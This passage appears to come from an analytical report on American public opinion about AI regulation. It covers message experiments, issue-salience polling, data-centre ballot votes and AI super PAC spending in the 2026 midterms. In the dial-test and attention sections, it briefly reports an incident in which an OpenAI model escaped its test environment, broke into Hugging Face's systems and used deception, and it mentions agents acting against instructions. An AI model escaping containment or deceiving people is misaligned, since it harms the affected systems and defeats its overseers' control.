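An experiment with 500 people in each group would therefore probably detect the effect on support for a pause but miss the effect on support for an off switch, even if the description persuaded the same share of people not already in favor. In practice the two effects would differ more, since the 14% who hold out against a popular rule are probably harder to persuade than average. When most people already support a rule, a description can also turn mild approval into strong conviction without changing the number who say "yes".

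The ceiling may explain part of Johanna's result. She copied her policy questions from Elsey and Moss, who had found much more support for the agency than for a pause. A frightening article has more room to raise support for the pause, and its effect differed from those of the other two articles on that question. A good test of whether worry increases support would therefore use a contested measure, such as a pause, a compute limit or a licence that raises prices.

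In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the rise in concern about job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic about AI and jobs before they read the statement. Those who were already pessimistic had less room to become more concerned.

The ceiling is only part of the explanation, since a message can also raise concern without giving people a reason to think a rule would help. Johanna's hopeful article did well partly because its readers thought regulation could work. An article that dwells only on the danger may leave people frightened and sceptical of every remedy, much as Hou and colleagues' readers became less confident in testing. Many Americans already doubt that the government can regulate AI well. A campaign for safety evaluations therefore probably has to explain both why a system is dangerous and how testing would catch it.

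### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues re-interviewed 2,991 of their respondents in December 2024 and January 2025. By then the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. The researchers note that reminding people of a subject tends to have shorter-lived effects than giving them new information. They also note that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys.

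This is weaker evidence of fading than it seems. If the groups kept their original proportions, the comparison between the pessimistic and control groups had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the researchers would probably have missed an effect that had shrunk by half. Also, around 40% of those re-interviewed had read an article or blog post about AI or automation. If some people in the control group had read similar warnings in the meantime, the gap would have closed without anyone in the pessimistic group returning to their earlier views.

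Still, research on persuasion in general suggests that most of the effect of a single message wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people argued by text with either an AI system or a skilled human persuader. When the researchers contacted them again in September, the AI conversations retained about 14% of their original effect, and the human ones no longer had a detectable effect. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers detectably influenced a new donation about four and a half months later.

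Political campaigns repeat their messages, and repeated warnings may have effects that a single reading can't reveal. Hou and colleagues raise this possibility for the language people use about AI. However, opposing campaigns repeat their messages too. The experiments so far show that a warning can change opinion on the same day, which is useful to a campaigner just before a vote, but they give little reason to expect one alarming article to create lasting demand for safety measures.

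### Leading with extinction or with everyday harms

Campaigners for AI safety measures disagree about which danger to mention first. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children scored nearly as high, with the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and extinction did worst. Extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

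This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, because respondents had to choose among them. But a ranking can't show whether the low-ranked messages work, since three would have come last even if all 18 had made people more willing to act. The test had no control group, and it measured only what people thought would move them. A theme's score also depends on the particular messages chosen to represent it. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have ranked in the middle. And since Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action in general, someone who chose a message about jobs may have had a petition against layoffs in mind.

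Johanna's readers took the danger more seriously after an article on extinction, and readers of both the frightening and the hopeful articles became slightly more inclined to look for information and talk about it. These results weaken Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people tend to dismiss reminders of death. She also found that the frightening article was less credible, which fits Trippenbach and colleagues' other argument, that extinction is hard to relate to.

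The better score for weapons suggests that extinction scores worse because it is abstract, more than because it is terrible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports this. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. The second instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering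 to them.

Slovic and colleagues' work on accidents as signals would predict this reaction, because the incident suggested that the developers didn't fully control their system. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ending with specific rules such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

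Small groups like these can help a campaigner write a better script by showing which arguments people find hard to believe, what they misunderstand and how they reply, but they can't show how many Americans would react the same way. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an open admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not be the only reason the later script worked better. It also didn't test the sequence in a different order. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that describing future dangers may not have been needed to win support for the rules.

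Everyday harms can be exaggerated too. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, tested a political advertisement on AI and jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the script's prediction that 75% of jobs would be lost within five years had no credible basis. The test measured how far voters moved towards Democratic candidates, so even a large effect would not show whether the advertisement increased support for a safety measure. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign about everyday harms could let opponents dismiss AI risk as a moral panic.

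On present evidence, opening with everyday harms is better for getting people's attention, while warning about extinction is more useful for winning support for a drastic measure such as a pause. Using both makes sense if a real incident connects them, though the case for presenting everyday harms first rests on a few focus groups. The choice may make little difference to support for popular measures such as independent testing, because most people already agree with them.

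None of these researchers has reported whether describing extinction or everyday harms does more to raise support for the same safety measure. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. In their second experiment, 3,000 people saw headlines about extinction, everyday harms, or AI's benefits, or saw no headlines, and the researchers added a question on support for AI governance. They have published the data, so anyone can check which headlines changed that support.

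## How much AI matters to voters and whether attention fades

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. When Pew asked half of the sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, 2% named technology or AI. Even if everyone in that 2% was very concerned, they would make up only about one in 25 of the very concerned. People can worry about AI and favour strict rules for it without it being the issue they most want candidates to discuss.

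### Three ways to measure salience

Pollsters measure how much an issue matters with open questions, lists and ratings. Gallup uses an open question, asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them answers to choose from. The category nearest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, never rose above 1% between January and September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In July, at most about six of 1,200 respondents gave an answer in that category. Respondents may name several problems, so people who put something else first could still have added AI.

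Every month the polling firm Echelon Insights shows voters a list of sixteen issues, which can remind them of ones they might not have thought of, and asks them to choose the biggest and second biggest. In the July results, published by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% chose AI first and another 2% chose it second. The combined 4% was little changed from 3% in April.

AI's figure was much higher in Navigator Research's October poll, at 21%, partly because each person chose five issues. AI received only about 4% of all the choices people made. But cost of living, the top issue, received only about 12%, so AI is much closer to the top issue here than on Echelon's list. AI seems to be a common fourth or fifth priority and very rarely a first.

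Offering a list of issues strongly affected the answers in Pew's July survey. Half the sample answered an open question, and the other half chose from five issues or wrote in another. Health care got 4% on the open question and 19% on the list, and education got 1% and 5%. The share giving no answer was 27% on the open question and 2% on the list. AI wasn't on the list, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report it separately. A pollster who leaves AI off a short list will therefore find almost no interest in it, even if many people would have chosen it.

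When a poll has respondents rate each issue separately, they can call AI important without ranking it above other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, taken on 8–12 October, in which 85% counted the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war in Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of the five issues among the most important.

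| How the pollster asked | Poll | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, most important problem | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% | 28% (government and poor leadership) |
| Open question, one issue for candidates | Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | 2% | 27% (the economy) |
| List of sixteen, one choice | Puck, July 2026 | 2% | 29% (cost of living) |
| List, five choices | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% | 61% (inflation and cost of living) |
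| Each issue rated separately | EconoTimes, October 2026 | 35% | 85% (the economy) |

When people could choose only one issue, AI's share was about a fourteenth of the leading issue's. It was a third when they had five choices and two-fifths when they rated each issue separately. The single-choice figure is the best guide to whether AI decides votes, because a voter has only one vote in each race. The separate ratings are more useful to a politician who wants to know whether anyone would welcome a speech or a bill about AI.

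In the same AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters said new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress (*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, Sanders and Catalini, 2026). That is about the same share as for investigating the Trump administration and more than the three in ten for ending military aid to Israel, but half the share for lowering the cost of living. Roughly as many people want Congress to act on AI as say it matters to their vote, although the two questions were worded differently and the results cover different groups.

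### Twenty-ninth out of 39

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but reported that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* cited the same ranking as evidence that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion.

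An issue's rank depends on what else is on the list. Blue Rose's 39 issues include gas prices and child care, which someone answering Echelon's question would probably count under the cost of living. Dividing one large worry into several pushes everything below it further down. On Echelon's shorter list in July, AI was joint tenth of sixteen by first or second choice, still behind the environment and climate change, which had 6%. Near the bottom of a list, a difference of one or two percentage points can move an issue several places. Ranks also shift as concern about other issues changes. Pew found that the share of adults very concerned about gas prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July, so AI may since have lost its lead over gas prices.

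ITIF dismisses the Blue Rose report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, and the report's final slides do compare videos by how much they help Democrats. That is a good reason for caution about its conclusions on which slogans work. It is a weaker objection to the ranking, since a firm that wanted to sell AI as a campaign theme would have had little reason to rank it 29th.

AI is a low priority for people outside America too. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

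### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on the environment by the economist Anthony Downs, gives the classic account of why public attention fades. His "issue-attention cycle" begins with a problem that worries experts but not the public. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue replaces the problem in the news. Interest then stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals, but the problem usually gets more attention than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm keep working on it.

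Downs thought the issues likely to go through this cycle share three features: a minority suffers far more than everyone else, the arrangements responsible benefit a majority or a powerful few, and the subject isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI has the first two, at least for now, but not the third. Few people have lost a job or a relative because of AI, while many use it, and the companies that sell it are powerful. But new models keep doing things that older ones couldn't, which gives journalists a new story each time, whereas polluted rivers looked much the same from year to year. AI might therefore go through many short cycles instead of one long one.

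Attention to an issue can fall steeply. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on the public's priorities, reports answers to an open question that let adults name up to five problems for the government to work on. In December 2025, 4% named abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier and close to the 2% of 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Mentions of the environment, Downs's own example, fell from 21% to 12% over the same year, though 12% is still a respectable share for an issue the public discovered more than fifty years ago.

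Attention to an issue sometimes seems to fade only because people describe the same worry in different words. Mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17% in that year, while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Something similar could happen with AI if people who now say "AI" start to say "layoffs" or "electricity bills".

### What happened after four events

Google reports interest in a search term relative to its busiest moment in the period, which is set at 100. Trippenbach and colleagues found searches for "AI regulation" near zero until August 2025, which means that few people searched for it compared with the peak, not that nobody did. With that caveat, their search data are the best record of how the public reacted to the main events of 2023 and 2025.

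**The 2023 open letters.** In May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and company heads signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt of its kind at winning press and public attention. Yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

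In November 2023 the British government brought ministers and AI companies together at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced systems. The summit didn't noticeably increase searches either. Newspapers and governments had discovered the problem, in Downs's sense, but most of the public had not. The limited public alarm seems to have declined, since fewer Americans were concerned about extinction by AI at the end of 2024 than in 2023.

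Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply in late August 2025 after reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager. By December AI still wasn't a leading issue. Only 7% of Navigator's respondents put it among their top five priorities, and it was missing from the ten most common answers to AP-NORC's open question, the tenth of which was given by 13% of respondents. These polls don't show whether the story had raised AI from an even lower level. Blue Rose found that AI gained more importance than any other issue in the year to spring 2026, which suggests that some of the interest lasted, though many other AI developments that year could also have contributed.

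Reports emerged in summer 2026 of AI agents acting against instructions, including the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The share of Navigator's respondents putting AI in their top five issues was 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It had risen four points in the eight months before August, then rose ten points in the next two months. The timing fits the incidents, but it also fits an election campaign in which candidates were arguing about data centres, and the polls don't show how much each contributed.

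Whatever public attention the events of 2023 drew therefore faded, while attention was still rising in early October 2026. The suicide drew an intermediate reaction, with a burst of searches and at most a modest gain in AI's priority. Two months is too short to show that the latest rise will last. In December 2024, two and a half years after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, 16% of people still listed abortion, but that share fell by more than half over the next twelve months.

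### Worry, support and attention over time

If worry drove both support for regulation and attention to AI, the three should rise and fall together. They haven't.

| Measure | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Dec 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry: more concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 50% | – | – | 52% | – |
| Worry: AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | – | 55% | – | 53% |
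| Support: want more regulation (Navigator Research) | – | – | 60% | – | – | 66% |
| Attention: AI among top five priorities (Navigator Research) | – | – | 7% | – | 11% | 16%, then 21% |
| Attention: biggest or second-biggest issue (Puck, Echelon Insights) | – | – | – | 3% | 4% | – |

Worry about AI rose in 2025 on Quinnipiac's question and then levelled off, while Pew's measure barely moved in three years. Attention to AI tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, mostly after worry had stopped rising. The increase probably came from people who were already uneasy and began to think the president and Congress should deal with AI soon.

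Support for more regulation rose by six points over the same ten months. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of about four points, so the rise is probably real but small. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* gives the December result as a net 48 points in favour of more regulation, which implies that about 12% wanted less. That share was still 12% in October, so the gain came from people who had wanted no change or had no opinion.

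No comparable series on regulation goes back to 2023. The closest substitute is polling on a pause, which a majority already supported in spring 2023. That support has changed little since. Majorities favored both a pause and more regulation before the public paid much attention to AI. When only 7% put AI among their top five priorities, 60% wanted more regulation.

The 66% majority for more AI regulation would be unlikely to disappear if attention faded. At least two-thirds of these supporters don't rank AI among their five priorities, since only 21% of respondents do. They would presumably keep telling pollsters they want more regulation, but the other third would put less pressure on politicians.

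### Why a popular rule can still fail

A politician has to consider how many people would change their vote over an issue, as well as how many hold each opinion. Suppose that 86% of a district supports a testing law and 9% opposes it, but only 1% of supporters would switch their vote over it, compared with 10% of opponents, some of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. Backing the law would then win 0.86% of the vote and lose 0.9%, so the politician would do slightly better by opposing it.

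In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would be most important to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living and 74% the economy. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer on AI. Polls at the time supported this view, but staff who didn't revise it would have missed the rise in AI's importance to voters in autumn.

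Culpepper's argument about quiet politics is that companies and officials settle the details between them when few voters are watching. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the same for AI, pointing to the success of the American cryptocurrency lobby and to the political funds that AI's supporters have set up in imitation of it. Schneier on Security describes a clear conflict between opinion and policy. More than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a hand in AI policy, but President Trump later issued an order against state AI laws, as the industry had asked him to do.

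That example also shows a limit of the argument, because the organised group that wins when voters aren't paying attention isn't always the industry. Congress had earlier defeated a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, although hardly any voters named AI as a priority. State officials had their own power to protect, so legislators heard from them as an organised group even though the wider public was quiet.

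An issue can rank low with voters and still influence politicians. On Echelon's July list, gun rights came below AI, with 1% choosing them first and 2% first or second, yet few American politicians would ignore gun owners. Those voters belong to organisations that tell them how each legislator voted, and they know which party agrees with them. People who want AI regulated mostly lack both advantages. When Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither, the highest figure among the twelve subjects in Daniller and colleagues' survey. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit. On AI, 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. Voters who care a great deal about AI can't easily express that at the ballot box if both candidates seem to offer the same thing.

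### The reply that attention is rising

Supporters of safety measures can answer that this is changing. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes on Navigator's list, and it had grown more than any other issue that year. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that unless the gains from AI are widely shared, the backlash will grow until no government can keep a permissive policy. It also recommends letting the government test the most powerful models before release, as it does with medicines.

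The polling behind this reply has weaknesses. An issue that starts at 7% can triple much more easily than one that starts at 40%. Blue Rose and Navigator, the two pollsters that found the fast growth, both work on the Democratic or progressive side. Their figures may still be right, but it would help to see the same rise in other polls. Gallup's open question showed no increase up to September, and Echelon's list had shown almost none by July, before most of Navigator's rise. An increase in fourth and fifth choices wouldn't show up in either poll, so all three results could be accurate. That would mean many more people think AI belongs on the agenda, but the number who would put it at the top has barely changed.

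Politicians can also make AI matter more to voters. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quotes an analyst who is watching for a politician to do for AI what Trump did for trade in 2016, when he turned anger about lost industrial jobs into a new coalition. If one party took up licensing or testing as its own cause, the 51% who agree with neither party would have a reason to choose, but the present agreement between the parties' voters might end.

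Campaigns outside the parties have also raised the salience of neglected issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite civil rights, climate and gun rights, along with research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a change in policy since 1945. But a list of successes doesn't show how often campaigns work, because it leaves out the groups that tried and failed.

Downs's account gives campaigners a reason to act while attention is high, even if it is bound to fade. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, near the height of public alarm about pollution, and the agency kept working after the alarm subsided. A testing body or licensing agency for AI could also outlast public concern, whereas a promise to legislate later would depend on people still caring.

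The greater difficulty is that rising attention may go to issues other than the safety of AI models. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to EconoTimes. That is high for the strongest answer on the scale, which 47% gave for the war in Iran. A politician could respond to those voters with a planning rule or a new electricity tariff and never mention model safety.

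## What voters and lawmakers did

In the US congressional elections on 3 November 2026, voters also decided 41 local contests over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. Unlike answers to a poll, these votes could deprive a town of tax revenue and construction jobs. But none of the ballots proposed a safety measure, so the results show more clearly how people feel about the buildings than what they want done about AI.

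### The votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, breaks down the results. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

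Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures on the same day and 46 wins for the restrictive side. His count differs slightly from Ballotpedia's, partly because he included seven moratoriums in Maine and Ballotpedia included three. The measures in his tally drew roughly 260,000 votes, well under 1% of a midterm electorate, and the restrictive side won 73% of them. Its share of the vote depended on the ballot question.

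| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Procedure, such as zoning or a public vote on big developments | 5 | 51% |

(The 47th measure, in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from developers who wanted a tax break, and passed with 87%.)

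The procedural measures are closest in form to what safety campaigners want, since a licence or an evaluation also sets up a process without deciding its result. Large majorities support such processes in polls, but these measures averaged barely half the vote. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Five small contests can't prove much, especially since the ballots never mentioned data centres and some people dislike zoning whatever its purpose. Still, people seem more willing to vote against something they can picture than for a procedure to judge it.

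Opponents had to gather signatures to put many of these measures on the ballot, so the votes took place where opposition was already organised. The CBS News exit poll found similar views elsewhere, with 76% of respondents opposing a data centre in their community. Opposition was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans. According to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at a Newsweek event, Mills reported that places passing restrictions differed little by party.

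Opinion has turned against data centres, but probably less sharply than some comparisons suggest. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, in which 44% supported building data centres and 42% opposed it. That poll asked about data centres in general, whereas the exit polls asked about the voter's own community. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters this year, they split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

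### Whether these were votes for AI safety

People's objections to data centres had more to do with bills and water than with AI. TrueDot.ai, a polling firm, asked 1,952 registered voters just before the election what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% named environmental damage and 15% named effects on their quality of life, such as noise.

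General unease about AI probably strengthened opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters' views of data centres were linked to their views of AI. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and Cygnal's Brent Buchanan heard focus groups call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some participants wondered whether the centres would be used to watch them. The link between the two views doesn't show which came first, since someone angry about a power bill may come to dislike AI as a result. The worries Buchanan and Persily described also have little to do with dangerous models.

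The bans above a power threshold, mostly 25 megawatts, somewhat resemble a compute limit. If an AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 chips. At 2023 speeds, those chips could pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over two weeks. A town that bans such a site therefore turns away a building where a company could train a powerful model. But the company can build it in another county, and the total amount of computing stays about the same. The bans gave voters who wanted a quiet road what they asked for, but did very little to slow AI down.

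This supports the grievance view. It also weakens the shallow-support view, because people turned out and voted much as they had told pollsters they would. But this applies only to data centres, as there has been no comparable vote on licensing or testing.

### Over half of voters, or 1%

CBS News reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. A week after the election, Buchanan said that AI was the main driver for 1%. These figures are compatible because the two polls used different formats, as polls before the election had. The exit poll let people rate each issue separately, whereas Cygnal's poll had them choose one main issue. The polls also covered different topics, data centres in one and AI in the other, so someone who voted over an electricity bill might call data centres a major factor but name the cost of living, not AI, as the main one.

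In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares said the same of government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

In an experiment that Lundry describes, TrueDot reproduced most of the gap within a single survey. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% of all respondents reported an influence. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, the 24-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. Many people will therefore say an issue influenced their vote unless they can first say that it did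 not.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres influenced their vote a lot or somewhat, asked directly | TrueDot | 57% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | NBC News exit poll | 56% |
| The same as the first row, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot | 33% |
| Data centres were "crucial" | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| Data centres were the most important issue | TrueDot | 3% |
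| AI was what drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% |

OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and had an interest in a low figure. But the comparison between random halves doesn't depend on who paid, and an NBC News poll in October also found that 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centres, points out that 3% is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024.

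The best estimate is that data centres influenced 33% of voters, but far fewer would have switched parties over them. According to CBS News, most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area still voted Republican. For many of the 33%, candidates' positions probably strengthened a choice they had already made.

Buchanan's poll also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. People who voted on other issues may still support Congress regulating AI.

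### Candidates who ran on AI

Several Democrats who attacked data centres won important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Georgia, Texas and Ohio as states where Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorship.

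These wins are weak evidence that the issue helped, because Democrats did very well in 2026 whatever they campaigned on, with a net gain of 262 seats in state legislatures. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left the parties less to disagree about. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, but neither explanation has been tested.

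Public opinion seems to have moved politicians who were not leading the attack. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said that Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

Far fewer candidates ran on safety measures. One was Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) noted that he tied AI explicitly to jobs and affordability. Even in his race, then, support for a ban couldn't be separated from worry about wages.

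### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

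The hardest-fought race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed AI rules. Still, other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing a safety law attracts expensive attacks, and that deterrent may matter more to the industry than who holds the seat.

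Leading the Future mostly avoided competitive races after that. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

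Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But crypto groups provided about $170 million of the money, including $64 million spent to keep Brown out of the Senate, so this result is mostly about crypto.

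Curi reports that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Voters who saw them may not have known that AI regulation was at stake, so a candidate's win or loss can't show what those voters thought of it. The spending suggests that people on both sides, who had a great deal of money and good polling, thought other issues would win more votes. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, except that here both sides had money.

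### Which party voters trusted

Pollsters disagreed on whether AI helped either party. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy and the rest were almost evenly divided, and the AP-NORC poll in September found much the same. That month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported "a significant advantage" for Democrats among likely voters. After the election, the climate campaign group Climate Power released an exit poll by Hart Research that put Democrats 21 points ahead on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

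Pew's offering "neither" as an answer can't fully explain the difference between the polls, because the parties would still have been tied if the 51% had split like everyone else. Either people who like neither party lean towards the Democrats when pressed, or the polls reached different people. Hart also asked about data centres, which Democrats had spent months attacking, and interviewed voters in an election that Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. The 21-point lead it found therefore shows little about whom people trust to write rules for advanced models. The Pew and AP-NORC polls are more relevant to those rules, and they suggest that neither party had won the public's confidence by September.

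### What local officials say they favour

Officials' own opinions could matter as much as voters' when the public pays little attention. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT (*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between them.

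The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. In 2022, 37% expected them to be positive and 35% negative, while a year later 22% expected positive effects and 55% negative ones. Worry and support for regulation rose together, as the demand view predicts, although the release of ChatGPT could have raised both separately. The parties differed less over what they expected of AI than over what they wanted done about it, as they do among the general public.

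| Policy | Share of officials who thought it would benefit the country |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% |
| Retraining for workers | 76% |
| Rules ensuring that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust rules | 58% |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% |
| Audits of AI used in hiring | 52% |
| Universal basic income | 24% |

Only the third policy is close to a safety measure, and it covers unfair decisions as well as dangerous failures. Hatz and colleagues' results therefore suggest that officials are open to regulation, but do not show that they want licences or compute limits.

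Across the two surveys, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. By 2026, many local governments were deciding whether to approve data centres, and some voters overruled them. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, overturned their village's terms for two data centres and a gas plant by about 80%, and Wilmington's voters reversed their council's rezonings by a similar margin. Public opinion clearly changed the result in these towns because the law let residents vote on it.

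### State safety laws

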